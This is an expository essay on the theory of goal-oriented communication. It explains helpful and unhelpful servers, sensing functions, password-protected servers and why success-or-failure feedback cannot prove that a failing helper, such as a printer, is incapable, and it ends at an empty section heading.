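# Why success-or-failure feedback cannot certify that a failing helper is incapable

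## The framework: a user, an unknown server and a judge of success

The theory of goal-oriented communication, a branch of theoretical computer science, deals with a party that needs help from another party whose language it does not know. In the standard example, a computer has a page to print and the printer is able to print it, but the computer has no information about which file format the printer accepts. It can send the page in one format, check what comes out, and try another. If nothing legible ever comes out, what can we conclude about the printer?

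Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, call a helper helpful if some user could achieve the goal with it, so one user's failures don't rule out that another user could have succeeded. They are even weaker evidence that the printer is unable to print. Can feedback that reports only success or failure ever show that a failing helper is incapable? Answering this requires exact definitions of a goal, help and feedback, which the theory supplies.

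### From one computation to any goal

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication deals with sending data across a noisy channel. It assumes that sender and receiver have already agreed on a protocol, and it does not consider the meaning of the data. Goldreich and his co-authors take up the complementary problem, in which the channel works but the parties have agreed on nothing. In everyday computing, a third party provides the missing protocol. Juba and Sudan (2007) point out in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* that a computer connected to a new printer downloads a driver written by someone who knew both machines. They asked whether the two machines could communicate without that third party.

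In the framework's own illustration, Alice, an extraterrestrial, sends a radio message to Bob on Earth, and the two share no language. Understanding her can't require Bob to arrive at the translation a bilingual would have given him, because that is too much to ask. If Alice's dictionary swaps "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise", the conversation can still make perfect sense to both sides, and nothing in it exposes the swap. *Compatibility among Diversity* (Juba, 2013) cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation to make the same point, that nobody can solve the problem of learning a partner's whole codebook in full generality. In the framework, the conversation therefore counts as a success if Bob gets what he wants from it.

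In the first version of the theory, Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no problem that is too hard for him. He runs a randomised algorithm whose running time is bounded by a power of the input's length, while Alice may have any amount of computing power. The main result of *Universal semantic communication I* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a power of the input's length. For these problems, a single Bob can get correct answers from every Alice who is powerful enough and helpful to somebody. Outside PSPACE, no Bob can do this for a sufficiently broad class of Alices. A class is broad in this sense if, for every Alice in it, it also contains every version of her that speaks through an efficiently computable and invertible dictionary. Somewhat surprisingly, the limit depends on what Bob can check rather than on Alice's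 power. He can use only answers he can check, and PSPACE is exactly the class for which a limited questioner can check the claims of an all-powerful, untrusted answerer.

Printing does not fit this mould. The computer already knows what the page looks like, so there is no computation to hand over. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, made a first attempt at goals of any kind, with the printer among their examples. Oded Goldreich then joined them, and the three rebuilt the theory in a technical report of 2009, which they revised several times before the journal version, *A theory of goal-oriented communication* (2012), came out in the Journal of the ACM. The general theory no longer depends on a helper with superior computing power. A printer may compute far less than the laptop that feeds it; what the laptop lacks is ink and paper. (Recent wireless engineering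 uses "goal-oriented communication" in a different sense, that of sending only the information useful for a task when bandwidth, energy or time is short, as Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*.)

### Three parties and a referee

The three parties in the model are a user, a server and the world. The user has a goal and seeks the server's help with it. The world is the environment in which both act, and it includes everything else relevant to the goal, even other programs on the user's own machine. The parties interact in rounds. In each round, every party reads the messages that have just arrived, updates its internal state, and sends new messages to the other two. A message from the user to the world is an action, and a message from the world to the user is an observation.

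Each party follows a strategy, which is a function that takes the party's current state and incoming messages to a new state and a set of outgoing messages (Definition 3.1 in the manuscript of February 2011). A strategy may toss coins. A printer's firmware is a strategy, and so is software that converts every page to PDF before sending it. The user does not know which server it will face. An adversary picks the server from a class of possible servers, written 𝒮, and the user has to deal with whichever it gets.

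Goals are awkward to define in this set-up because the user's strategy and the server's can both vary, so the bits that pass between them have no fixed meaning. For example, "the printer received the right file" describes a different string of bits for every printer. The theory therefore defines goals by their effect on the world. A referee R takes the entire history of the world's states, over an endless run, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure (Definition 3.2). A goal is a pair G = (𝒲, R), where 𝒲 is the set of ways in which the world might behave (Definition 3.4). 𝒲 is a set because the world can present the user with many situations, such as any sequence of pages to print. Each behaviour W in 𝒲 may also involve chance.

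Printing is simple to describe in this notation. In round r, the world sends the user a bit b_r, which stands for the page. The user can send a message to the printer in round r + 1, and the printer can send one to the world in round r + 2. The referee checks whether the printer's message equals b_r (Example 3.8). The user cannot print the bit without the printer, so it can succeed only by getting the right message to the printer in time.

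What a server must contribute depends on the goal. For printing, it must perform an action. Goldreich and his co-authors also describe a user who consults a weather service to decide whether to take an umbrella; that server must know about the weather. In the delegated computations of 2008, the server must compute something that a sufficiently powerful user could have computed alone. Some goals can't be achieved with any server's help. If the world tosses a fresh coin in every round and the user has to name the result without any information about it, the server is not to blame for the failures (Example 3.6). Goldreich and his co-authors exclude such goals and consider only those that some pair of user and server can achieve.

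The referee is a theoretical device, and the user need not receive its verdict. For example, a laptop may print successfully on a printer in another building without receiving any confirmation. The verdict also depends only on the world's states, which the user and the server bring about together, so it does not score them separately. A zero means that this user with this server, in this world, did not produce what the goal requires.

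### Compact goals and one-shot goals

A verdict on an endless run would be of little use if nothing before the end of time bore on it. Most of the theory is therefore about compact goals, in which a running verdict accompanies the run. A function R′ looks at the world's current state and returns 1 (going well), 0 (a failure) or ⊥ (no verdict yet). The run as a whole succeeds if and only if two conditions hold (Definition 3.9):

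- R′ returns 0 only finitely many times;
- R′ never returns ⊥ for ever: after every round there is a later one with a definite verdict.

Many compact goals consist of an endless series of sessions and are achieved if all but finitely many sessions succeed. An office that prints all day has such a goal. Each print job is a session, and a hundred spoiled pages in the first week don't matter as long as the spoiling eventually stops.

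A one-shot goal is a single such job. The interaction ends, and the referee judges it once, by the final state of the world. The user usually decides when to stop, and it must be confident of success before it does, because there is no later round to correct mistakes. A user with a compact goal can act on a guess, drop the guess when problems appear, and succeed in the long run without ever being sure.

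*Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) considers only forgiving goals, in which every finite history has some continuation that succeeds. If such a goal is also compact, a user that has misprinted a million pages has not yet failed at it, as far as the definition goes. Only an infinite record of failures would count as failing, and no user ever has one.

### Helpful servers

Goldreich and his co-authors define success for a pair, and they do it twice. A user strategy U and a server S achieve the goal if, for every behaviour W of the world, the run succeeds with probability 1 (Definition 3.13). This assumes a fresh start. Real users seldom get one: somebody who has spent an hour sending files in the wrong format has left the printer in some odd condition, with half a page in the feed and rubbish in the queue. The stronger notion, robust achievement, requires success from every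 state in which the whole system might find itself (Definition 3.14). Write Ω for the set of these states, σ₁ for the first one, and σ for the random run that follows when W, U and S interact from there. Then U and S robustly achieve G if

∀W ∈ 𝒲 ∀σ₁ ∈ Ω: Pr[R(σ) = 1] = 1.

Robustness makes trial and error reasonable, because early mistakes can't prevent later success. If U and S robustly achieve a compact goal, then a user who plays any other strategy for t rounds and then switches to U also achieves it (Proposition 3.15). This holds because U succeeds from every state, including whichever one the system is in after those t rounds, and the t rounds add only finitely many failures, which a compact goal allows.

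One-shot goals need a weaker version, since no user can succeed from a state in which the world has already ended the attempt in failure. Definition 6.2 covers only starting states in which the user's memory is blank and the world is not bound to stop in the next step, and it allows a negligible probability of error.

Now to help. A server S is helpful for the goal G, relative to a class 𝒰 of user strategies, if at least one strategy in the class robustly achieves the goal with it (Definition 4.1):

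∃U ∈ 𝒰 ∀W ∈ 𝒲 ∀σ₁ ∈ Ω: Pr[R(σ) = 1] = 1.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The server S is fixed first, so the strategy U may depend on it and can, for example, have S's file format written into it. The world's behaviour and the starting state come last, so the same strategy has to work for all of them. If U could depend on σ₁, the definition would admit servers that nobody can use without knowing their exact history.

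Goldreich and his co-authors let 𝒰 contain every strategy that a computer could carry out, unless they name a smaller class. Smaller classes matter when time is limited. Suppose the user wants answers to a hard problem D₀, but the server answers only questions about another problem D. If there is a fast way to translate questions about D₀ into questions about D, the server is helpful even relative to the class of fast strategies.

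Calling a server unhelpful is a strong claim, because negating the formula for helpfulness turns "there is a strategy" into "for every strategy". A server is unhelpful only if every strategy U in the class, not just the user's own, fails with it for some behaviour of the world and some starting state.

Helpfulness also differs from ability. When the user can reach its goal alone, any server satisfies the definition, even one that does nothing. Conversely, a server can have the ability without being helpful. Suppose a printer works well until it receives a malformed file, then locks permanently. No strategy can get a page out of it from the locked state, so it is unhelpful by Definition 4.1, even though its print head still works. Juba and Sudan had a subtler case in 2007. Their Alice works out the right answer to every question, but a new secret random bit in each round determines whether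 she flips it. Someone who knew the bits could recover the answers, but to Bob her replies look like coin tosses. To exclude her, Juba and Sudan required that the same Bob succeed with Alice after any previous conversation, an earlier form of the quantifier over σ₁.

### Two printers and no feedback

Example 4.2 is the smallest possible test of whether one user can work with every server in a class of helpful servers. It has two printers. S₀ prints the bit it receives, and S₁ prints the opposite bit. In symbols, Sᵢ receives b and sends b ⊕ i to the world, where ⊕ is addition without carrying, so b ⊕ 1 is the opposite of b. The two obvious users to match are U₀, which passes its bit on unchanged, and U₁, which inverts it first. When Uᵢ is given b and works with Sⱼ, the printed bit is b ⊕ i ⊕ j, which equals b exactly when i = j. Each printer therefore has a user that gets perfect results from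 it, so both printers are helpful.

Yet no single user can achieve the goal with both printers. The paper states this without proof, but it can be proved as follows. For any fixed sequence of bits from the world, the user sees the same thing with either printer, because neither printer sends anything back and the world sends the user only the next bit. Given the same coin tosses, the user therefore sends the same messages to both. Whatever bit it sends, one printer prints that bit and the other prints its opposite, so at least one of them is wrong in every round. If a run goes wrong only finitely often with S₀, the same coin tosses therefore go wrong with S₁ in all but finitely many rounds. The user's probabilities of success with S₀ and S₁ thus add up to at most 1, whereas achieving the goal with both would require each to be 1.

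In logical terms, "for every server there is a user" does not give "there is a user for every server":

∀S ∈ 𝒮 ∃U …  does not imply  ∃U ∀S ∈ 𝒮 …

A user of the second kind, with one strategy for the whole class, is called a universal user. Goldreich and his co-authors offer a version of the example in which one printer reads PostScript, the other reads PDF, and the user does not know which one it has. The example therefore does not depend on a contrived machine that inverts what it receives.

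An observer watching U₀ with S₁ would see every bit come out wrong, however long they watched. Yet S₁ is exactly as good a printer as its twin, since a user who inverted the bits would get a flawless page from it in the next round.

### Sensing: safe and viable signals

The user in this example has no sign of how things are going. In some neighbouring theories, the environment supplies one automatically. Marcus Hutter's universal agents, for instance, receive an explicit score for what they do. The theory of goal-oriented communication does not assume such feedback, so in general the user has to judge for itself whether it is succeeding. It does this with a sensing function, written U′, which belongs to a particular strategy U. The function takes the user's own state and returns 1 for a positive signal or 0 for a negative one. It can draw on messages from the world, the server or both. Juba's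 example is a user that steers warehouse robots from a distance and judges by its cameras whether a parcel has arrived.

A useful sensing function has two properties, and the weak versions of both are in Definition 3.16. It is safe for U and S if, whenever the run fails, negative signals keep coming without end. It is viable for U and S if negative signals stop at some point. In symbols, with σₜ for the state in round t:

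- safe: ∀W ∈ 𝒲 ∀σ₁ ∈ Ω, with probability 1: if R(σ) = 0, then U′(σₜ) = 0 for infinitely many t;
- viable: ∀W ∈ 𝒲 ∀σ₁ ∈ Ω, with probability 1: U′(σₜ) = 0 for only finitely many t.

A safe sensing function reports every failure to the user, but it can also give a negative signal during a success, so a negative signal doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. For example, if the warehouse cameras have no clear view of the delivery point, they may keep reporting "not there" long after the parcel has arrived. Juba considers this acceptable as long as the user has some way to get a positive signal, such as clearing the obstruction.

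If safety and viability both hold for the same U and S, then U and S robustly achieve the goal. Viability means that a run produces only finitely many negative signals, and safety means that a failed run would produce infinitely many. The run therefore does not fail, with probability 1. Stronger versions of the definitions limit how long the signals may take to settle. For one-shot goals, the signal must be right when the user stops, so safety means that the user almost never stops on a positive signal when the goal has failed (Definition 6.4).

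The user does not know its server, so the definitions have to extend to a class, and they do so unequally (Definition 3.19). A sensing function is safe for U and the class 𝒮 if it is safe with every S in 𝒮. It is viable for U and 𝒮 if it is viable with at least one:

- safe for the class: ∀S ∈ 𝒮, U′ is safe for U and S;
- viable for the class: ∃S ∈ 𝒮 such that U′ is viable for U and S.

This is because the user needs a warning with any unsuitable server, while a strategy made for PDF printers only needs to get positive feedback when it is used with a PDF printer.

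Safety and viability are each trivial to obtain alone. If U′ is 0 in every round, every failing run has infinitely many negative signals, so the function is safe with all servers. It is also useless, since a user who relied on it would abandon the right format as quickly as the wrong ones. If U′ is 1 in every round, it never gives a negative signal, so it is viable with all servers, but a user who relied on it would stay with the first format forever. Because this signal never warns of failure, it is safe for U and S exactly when they already robustly achieve the goal. Safety or viability alone gives the user no information about its situation beyond what it had before the first message.

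A single bit of accurate feedback gives both properties and now lets one strategy work with both printers. In Example 4.3, the world sends the user a pair (b, s) in each round, where b is the next bit to print and s indicates whether the referee is satisfied with the last bit the printer delivered. The user can take s as its sensing function. The user begins as U₀. It receives the first bit in round 1, the bit goes to the printer in round 2, and it comes out in round 3, when s indicates whether the referee is satisfied with it. If the referee is satisfied, the user remains U₀ for the rest of the run. If not, the user switches to U₁, loses the few bits that were already on their way, and prints correctly from then on.

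The bad verdict in round 3 shows only that the bit on the paper differed from the bit on the page, which depends on both U₀ and the printer. The user can conclude that the printer is S₁ only because the class contains just two printers. If the class also included a third printer that prints 0 whatever it receives, and the first bit were 1, the same verdict would fit a printer that no user can get to print the page correctly.

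## The four steps from a failed attempt to "it is incapable"

After a bad verdict like this one, the user may be tempted to conclude that its printer is incapable. To get there, it has to pass through a chain of claims:

- the user gets a negative signal while it follows the strategy U;
- U fails with the server S;
- every strategy in the class 𝒰 fails with S;
- every strategy whatsoever fails with S;
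- S lacks the ability.

Goldreich and colleagues do not set out this chain of claims, but their definitions are exact enough to test it. None of the claims follows from the one before it.

### From a negative signal to a failed strategy

Safe sensing allows false alarms, which can have ordinary causes. Juba and Sudan describe a user that collects new theorems and accepts each only if it comes with a proof. A server may know a true and interesting theorem but be "unable or unwilling" to prove it, and then the check fails even though the user wanted that theorem. They call a check well designed if every server that can help with the goal can also help some strategy pass the check.

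A well-designed check is possible for the hardest problems in PSPACE, because the user can build a proof of one answer from the server's answers to other questions of the same kind. A server that can answer these questions can therefore, in effect, prove its answers. This doesn't hold for every problem. Even in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, Goldreich and colleagues think it unlikely that access to correct answers always lets the user construct a proof. If they are right, a server could answer every question correctly and the user would still keep getting negative signals.

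A signal can also be out of date. In Example 4.18, the user learns the referee's verdict on each round only after a very long delay. A user that has just switched to the right file format will keep receiving bad verdicts on pages it sent in the wrong format, and would be mistaken to blame the new format for them.

Suppose, then, that the signal is accurate and immediate. The user now knows that something went wrong, but it can still achieve a compact goal after any finite number of failures. In Example 3.12, the world picks a whole number and the user makes one guess per session, learning each time only whether it was right. The user can guess 1, 2, 3 and so on, then repeat the right number forever once it finds it. If the number is one million, this strategy fails in 999,999 sessions, all accurately reported, and still achieves the goal. Goldreich and colleagues considered a definition that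 allowed no failures after a fixed round, but rejected it because they wanted a user to be able to succeed however late it adopts a good strategy.

A bad verdict is much stronger evidence against a strategy when the goal is one-shot, because a strategy that robustly achieves a one-shot goal with S may fail only with negligible probability. Negligible means that the probability shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of the size of the task. If the user sees a blank page, either the user was very unlucky or its strategy doesn't work with this printer. But if an earlier message was already on its way when the user started, and was about to end the job anyway, the blank page is no evidence against the strategy.

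For compact goals, something similar is possible if the sensing function has a deadline. Ordinary viability means only that negative signals stop at some point. Strong viability (Definition 3.17) adds a limit on how long that may take. Write s(σ₁) for the size of the starting state, a number that measures how complex the situation is, and let B be a function from sizes to numbers of rounds. Then U′ is strongly viable for U and S if there is such a B with

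∀W ∈ 𝒲 ∀σ₁ ∈ Ω: Pr[U′(σₜ) = 1 for every t ≥ B(s(σ₁))] ≥ 2/3.

The rounds before the deadline are a grace period, in which the system can recover from whatever happened earlier. If the probability is 1 instead of 2/3, strong viability holds perfectly. (The manuscript's short gloss on "perfectly" leaves out the deadline, but the proofs rely on it.)

The strongest negative inference in the theory comes from Claim 4.6.1, which concerns a user that works through a list of strategies U₁, U₂, … and abandons Uᵢ only if it gets a negative signal after the grace period of Uᵢ. If the sensing function of Uᵢ is strongly and perfectly viable with the server, no negative signals come after the grace period, so the user never abandons Uᵢ. A negative signal after the grace period therefore implies that the sensing function of Uᵢ is not strongly and perfectly viable with that server for that grace period,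 but it implies nothing about other strategies.

Even for this one pairing, the result doesn't establish that U fails with S, because U may work while its sensing function raises alarms. To conclude that U fails, the user must also assume that whenever U works with a server, its sensing is perfectly viable by the deadline.

Goldreich and colleagues come close to granting this assumption for one kind of goal, in which the world passes the referee's verdict to the user in every round. They state that this signal is strongly viable with every pair that robustly achieves the goal (the basis of Proposition 4.9), and in the proof of Theorem 4.10 they take the grace period to be a single round and the viability to be perfect. That seems too strong. Suppose a printer prints the wrong bit while its cable is loose, and in each round the cable has a probability of 1/2 of slipping into place for good.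 If the user passes its bits on unchanged, then with probability 1 only finitely many will be printed wrong, whatever state the system starts in, so the pair robustly achieves the goal. But a cable that starts loose is still loose after n rounds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so no deadline is certain to be met, and a bad verdict in round 50 would not justify giving up on the pair.

With the usual bound of 2/3, a late negative signal is evidence, not proof, because a pairing with strongly viable sensing can still produce one, with probability at most 1/3. The bound holds from every starting state, so the user can begin a new grace period from whatever state the system is in. If sizes stay fixed, the probability that such a pairing produces k late negative signals in a row, each after a new grace period, is at most 3⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 59,049 for ten signals.

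Definition 4.19 is a version that limits the number of negative signals instead of their timing. If a suitable pairing never produces more than B negative signals, then a pairing that produces B + 1 is unsuitable, however early they come. This version suits servers that make few mistakes but may make them late.

### From one failed strategy to all of them

Suppose the user has somehow established that U fails with S. A server is helpful if at least one strategy works with it, so the user has ruled out only one of infinitely many strategies. Sudan (2009) gives an everyday example in *Universal Semantic Communication*, a set of slides for a talk. Two people have the same permission to use a printer, but only one can print because the other has not installed it. The second person's attempts fail even though the printer works.

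The untried strategies can be simple translations of the one that failed. Let U be any strategy and f any dictionary, meaning a function that is quick to compute and to reverse. Let U^f be the strategy that applies f to every message U sends and f⁻¹ to every message it receives. Goldreich and colleagues call f a good translator for U and S if U^f achieves the goal with S. There are infinitely many dictionaries, so each strategy has infinitely many translated versions. The failure of one version need not be evidence against the others, and can even be evidence for them. In the example of the two printers, U₁ is U₀ with a dictionary that swaps 0 and 1. If the printer is known to be one of those two, the worse U₀ does, the better U₁ must do.

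The theory assigns no likelihood to the adversary's choice of server, so it gives no basis for judging the next format less likely to work after a thousand have failed, even though it may well look less promising. The user cannot rely on some tell-tale behaviour either, because in a rich enough class of servers no finite test separates the helpful ones from the useless ones.

If a colleague gets a page out of the printer, that proves it can print, no matter who the colleague is or how many people failed before. No number of blank pages can prove that it can't. One printed page doesn't prove that the printer is helpful, though, because that would require a single strategy that works for all behaviours of the world and from all starting states.

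### From one class of users to every user

Some classes are small enough that a user can check every member. Suppose an office has ten printer drivers, and the user has shown that each one fails with the new printer. The printer is then unhelpful relative to those ten drivers, but it might work with an eleventh that somebody writes later.

Juba and Sudan define helpfulness relative to a class of users because a server that helped only users with vastly more computing power than ours would be of no use to us. They restrict the class so that the user who succeeds is, in some sense, no more resourceful than the one who is asking. "Unhelpful" therefore describes how the server fares with users of that kind, and the same server can be helpful to a different class of users.

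One application involves a weak handheld device that needs a nearby server to solve a linear program, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The device has very little working memory, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Suppose the server solves every linear program correctly but requires users to follow a protocol that takes more memory than such a device has. The server could be unhelpful to all such devices, although a laptop would have no trouble using it.

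The laptop, however, could have solved the linear program alone. When a goal consists of computing something and some algorithm can do it, the class of all computable strategies includes a user that runs that algorithm and ignores the server. Every server is therefore helpful relative to that class, even one that sends nothing. So for a solvable problem, the claim that no user could succeed with a given server is always false. Printing is different, because a user cannot put ink on paper by computing alone.

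Classes of users can also differ in habits. Theorem 5.9 concerns users that reset the server at the start of every session. Goldreich and colleagues concede that this class is somewhat restricted, but they think it natural to expect helpful servers to help it too. A printer that needs one whole session to warm up after each reset is an exception, because it will never print a page for these users, though it will print every page after the first for someone who leaves it switched on.

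The conclusion a user can draw from failure also depends on how many errors it tolerates before giving up. Goldreich and colleagues define a server as helpful with B errors if some strategy in the class robustly achieves the goal with it and makes at most B errors on average, where B may depend on the size of the task. A user that always gives up after 100 spoiled pages might at best learn that the printer is not helpful with 100 errors, but the printer could still be helpful with 200.

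### From unhelpful to unable

Now grant the user everything so far: no strategy of any kind gets what the user wants from S. Does S lack the ability?

In a slide headed "Intelligence & Cooperation?", Sudan requires a useful server to be intelligent, meaning it can compute the answer f(x), and cooperative, meaning it communicates that answer to the user. The same slide combines these requirements in a formal definition, under which a server is helpful for f if some user gets f(x) from it for every question x and every starting state. A server that is not helpful lacks intelligence, cooperation, or both, and the definition does not show which.

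Sudan's next slide describes two attitudes to the case of an unhelpful server. On the "paranoid" view, the user must output either the right answer or a question mark, which means that it has no answer it can vouch for. On the "benign" view, the case doesn't matter, because everyone is helpful. Neither view has the user output a diagnosis of the server.

A server can be intelligent without being cooperative. For example, a server could work out and store the right answer to every question but send only empty messages. This silent solver sends the same messages as the trivial server T, which computes nothing. Goldreich and colleagues call a goal nontrivial if, for every user strategy U in the class, there is a behaviour W of the world with which the running verdict R′ never returns 1 when the server is T (Definition 4.22). The silent solver is unhelpful for every such goal. If the silent solver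 replaces T, the user and the world still receive the same messages, so they act as they would with T. With the W that defeats U when the server is T, R′ therefore still never returns 1. A compact goal can't succeed without good verdicts, so every U in the class fails, even though the server has all the answers.

One could object that an ability that never shows is not an ability. Juba and Sudan had some sympathy with this objection in 2007. They wanted a server's ability to solve a problem to depend on its "external characteristics", meaning how its outputs respond to its inputs, and by that standard the silent solver has no ability. The later theory has no separate definition of ability that would settle the question. We could call a server able if and only if some user could succeed with it. "No user can succeed" would then imply "unable" by definition, but "unable" would mean only "unhelpful".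 Anyone who uses "unable" in its ordinary sense, to say that a machine lacks the means to do something, still needs a reason to think that the ability would have shown if the machine had it.

Even if the helper had been capable, its ability often would not have shown, for reasons less contrived than silence. In Example 3.7, the world sends the user a hard question in round r and requires the answer in round r + 2. The question can't travel to the server and the answer back in that time, so no server can help, even one that solves every such question instantly. If only the deadline changes, to round r + 3, the same server can help a user that could not have found the answer alone.

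Help is also possible without ability, even when the user couldn't reach its goal alone. Suppose the user wants f(x) printed, where f is easy to compute (a goal that Juba and Sudan consider). If the server sends nothing, nothing gets printed, so the user needs the server's help. But the server doesn't have to be able to compute f, because the user can compute f(x) and send the result to an ordinary printer.

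Juba and Sudan did devise a test of computational ability. They introduce it with the example of a teacher who wants to be convinced that a student can solve certain problems. The test assumes that the server is either weak or strong. A weak server has a short program and needs at most t(n) steps, where n is the size of the test. A strong server can solve every problem that takes up to t(n) + t′(n) steps on a standard model of a computer, if the user talks to it through a suitable interpreter that runs in t′(n) steps. The user runs every program up to a certain length for at most t(n) + t′(n) steps, and requires the server's jth answer to be the opposite of the jth output of the jth program.

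No weak server can pass this test with a short interpreter. Together they amount to one of the programs on the list, so at that program's place they would have to contradict their own output. So if a short interpreter passes, the server is not weak. The user tries every short interpreter and declares the server weak if all of them fail. This is feasible because "short" means a length proportional to the logarithm of n, which leaves a manageable number to try.

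In this procedure, failure leads to a verdict of weakness, but only given a promise that the server belongs to one of the two kinds. Without that promise, the proof establishes only that the server is not of the strong kind or that it needs a longer interpreter. A server with great computing power that never reveals it through any interpreter belongs to neither kind, and the test would wrongly label it weak. Juba and Sudan state that the test succeeds only if we assume "an Alice who exhibits her powers". They also explain that no test could separate the weak servers from all others, because a server may run for far longer than t(n) steps and still give exactly the answers a weak one would.

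### A server that wants something in return

A server may also withhold its help until it is compensated. For most of their paper, Goldreich and colleagues give the server no goal of its own. Section 7 introduces a symmetric model in which every party may have a personal goal, and they mention a server whose goal is to be compensated for its help. In this model, the referee returns one verdict per party. With one user and one server, the pair (1, 0) means the user achieved its goal and the server did not. The parties achieve the global goal if every verdict is 1.

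Suppose a printer prints only after it receives a coin. In the symmetric model, a server's strategy is helpful to the user if some strategy in the user's class achieves the user's personal goal with it, regardless of the server's own goal. For the user, then, the coin is part of the protocol, like the file format. If some strategy in the class pays, the printer is helpful, and a user that has tried only free strategies has not yet found the right one. If no strategy in the class can pay, the printer is unhelpful relative to that class, but a user with money could still get a page from it. The printer's refusals can therefore mislead a user about whether it is helpful, even before the user considers whether it is able to print.

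The feedback doesn't distinguish a printer that is waiting for a coin from one that is broken. In the symmetric model, safety and viability relate a user's sensing function to the user's own verdict, which is 0 in both cases. The referee's list has a separate entry for whether the server is achieving its own goal, and the user might not see that entry.

Helpfulness in this model need not be mutual. A user with a convincing counterfeit coin gets its page and leaves the printer's owner unpaid, so the verdicts are (1, 0). Goldreich and colleagues also point out, without an example, that two strategies may each be helpful to the other side and still achieve neither party's goal when paired. For example, suppose a customer has money but pays only after receiving a page, and a printer has ink but prints only after being paid. Each would do its part if the other went first, but neither does, so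 the verdicts stay at (0, 0) forever.

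## Helpful servers that look exactly like useless ones

Goldreich and colleagues construct helpful servers that behave exactly like useless ones for longer than a given user is likely to keep testing. Some match a silent server, and others can be built to match any useless server. Goldreich and colleagues use these constructions to explain why a user that works with many servers must be slow and needs good feedback. The constructions also imply that a user who gets nothing from a printer, even after many attempts with many kinds of message, may be unable to tell whether it is broken or waiting for the right input.

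### Servers with a password

For any server S and bit string x, the password-protected server S^x checks whether each message from the user begins with x (Definition 4.23). If it does, S^x does what S would do on receiving the rest of the message. Otherwise, S^x sends empty messages to the user and the world, and its state does not change. S^x therefore behaves like the trivial server T with any user who never begins a message with x.

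S^x is still as helpful as S. Suppose the strategy U robustly achieves the goal with S, and let U^x act like U but put x in front of every message to the server. S^x strips off the password and handles the rest as S would, so the world receives the same messages as it would from U and S. U^x and S^x therefore achieve the goal too, with the same number of errors (Proposition 4.24). The proof requires the class of user strategies to contain U^x whenever it contains U, which is a mild demand because adding a fixed prefix takes hardly any computation.

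The server checks every message for the password because helpfulness requires success from any starting state. If one correct password opened the server for good, a user who arrived later would not know whether the next message should include it. When the server checks every message, the user can send the password every time. Wrong guesses also do no lasting harm. Unlike the printer that locks after a malformed file, S^x still accepts the right message after any number of wrong ones.

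To explain why a user needs a helpful partner, Juba and Sudan give the example of an Alice who refuses to communicate. A password-protected server refuses to communicate with almost everybody, yet it is still helpful. Such a server is not very unusual. Juba mentions protocols that begin with a "magic string", which identifies the protocol the user is following, and a server that uses one does not respond to anyone who leaves the string out. Common file formats have similar markers. A PDF file, for example, opens with the five characters %PDF-.

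### Half a million rounds of silence

Theorem 4.25 shows how long a user may have to wait before seeing any sign that a server can help. It applies to nontrivial goals, which no user can achieve with the trivial server. Printing is nontrivial because an empty message never matches the page.

The proof compares two runs of a fixed user strategy U, one with the server T and one with S^x. Both runs use the same coin tosses and the same behaviour W of the world, chosen to defeat U when the server is T. Until the user sends a message beginning with the password x, both servers send empty messages. The user and the world therefore receive the same messages in both runs and act the same way in the next round, so the runs can differ only after the user has sent the password. Until then, everything that the user observes or the referee could observe has the same distribution with the helpful server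 as with the trivial one.

The password x is ℓ bits long. Each message begins with only one ℓ-bit string, so m messages test at most m of the 2^ℓ possible passwords. If x was chosen at random, the probability that the user sends it within m rounds is at most m/2^ℓ. Clever guessing doesn't improve these odds, because every wrong guess gets the same empty reply, however close it was.

With ℓ = 20 there are 1,048,576 passwords, slightly more than there are six-digit codes. After 524,288 rounds, the probability that the user has hit on the right one is at most 1/2. At one message per second, those rounds take about six days. (With 40 bits, the user would need more than 17,000 years to get through half of the passwords.)

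Suppose for now that every silent round counts as an error, which is almost true of printing, where the referee starts to check in round 3. With probability at least 1/2, the user makes an error in every one of the 524,288 rounds, so the expected number of errors is at least 262,144. This is an average over all passwords, so for every user strategy, at least one 20-bit password leads to at least 262,144 expected errors. The true number is higher because this bound leaves out errors after the halfway point. Summing the probability that the user is still searching in each round gives about 524,000.

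Someone with the password on a sticky note makes no more errors than with the unprotected printer. This user differs from one without the password only by 20 bits of information. The printer's ability and helpfulness are the same in both cases.

The theorem itself guarantees far fewer errors, only 2^((ℓ−3)/2), or about 362 for a 20-bit password. The bound is weaker because it has to cover referees that may return no verdict in a round. Nontriviality requires only that the running verdict R′ never return 1 when the server is T. In any round it may return 0, which is an error, or ⊥, which means no verdict yet. Definition 4.15 uses the same b to limit both the expected number of 0s and the expected number of rounds that begin a stretch of more than b consecutive ⊥s. Shorter stretches of ⊥ do not count toward either limit.

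A long failure can therefore contain few errors. Goldreich and colleagues describe a sequence of verdicts for a server that never sends the world anything. In rounds 1 to 4 every second verdict is 0, in rounds 4 to 16 every fourth, in rounds 16 to 64 every eighth, and so on, with ⊥ in between. Nothing goes right in the first 1,048,576 rounds, yet they contain at most 2,046 zeros and never 1,024 ⊥s in a row. The proof counts at least √m errors in m rounds without a good verdict, because fewer zeros mean longer gaps between them. Under this counting rule, the same 524,288 silent rounds as before give about 724 errors, and the probability of 1/2 halves the expected number to 362.

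In 2007, Juba and Sudan gave an earlier version of the argument, in which Bob needs answers to one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Each Alice in their family expects a different password, so a Bob who stops before he has had time to try them all may have to answer without Alice's help. His answer could still be right if he can solve the problem alone. They therefore had to assume that some problems in PSPACE have no fast randomised algorithm, which is widely believed but unproven. The later theorem requires only that the goal be nontrivial, so it needs no unproven assumption when the goal is printing.

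Juba adds that most of the passwords take many rounds to find, not just an unlucky few. After 1,000 rounds, a user has tried at most 1,000 of the 20-bit passwords, so more than 99.9% of these printers would have stayed silent, though all of them are helpful. The theorem also explains why Goldreich and colleagues are content with a universal user that tries one strategy after another, since no cleverer method could avoid this kind of delay for a family like this one. Juba (2011), in *Conditions for efficiency in finite executions*, reaches a similar conclusion about one-shot goals. If a class of servers has no suitable shared notion of which user strategies are "natural", no single efficient user can work with the whole class.

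### The hybrid server

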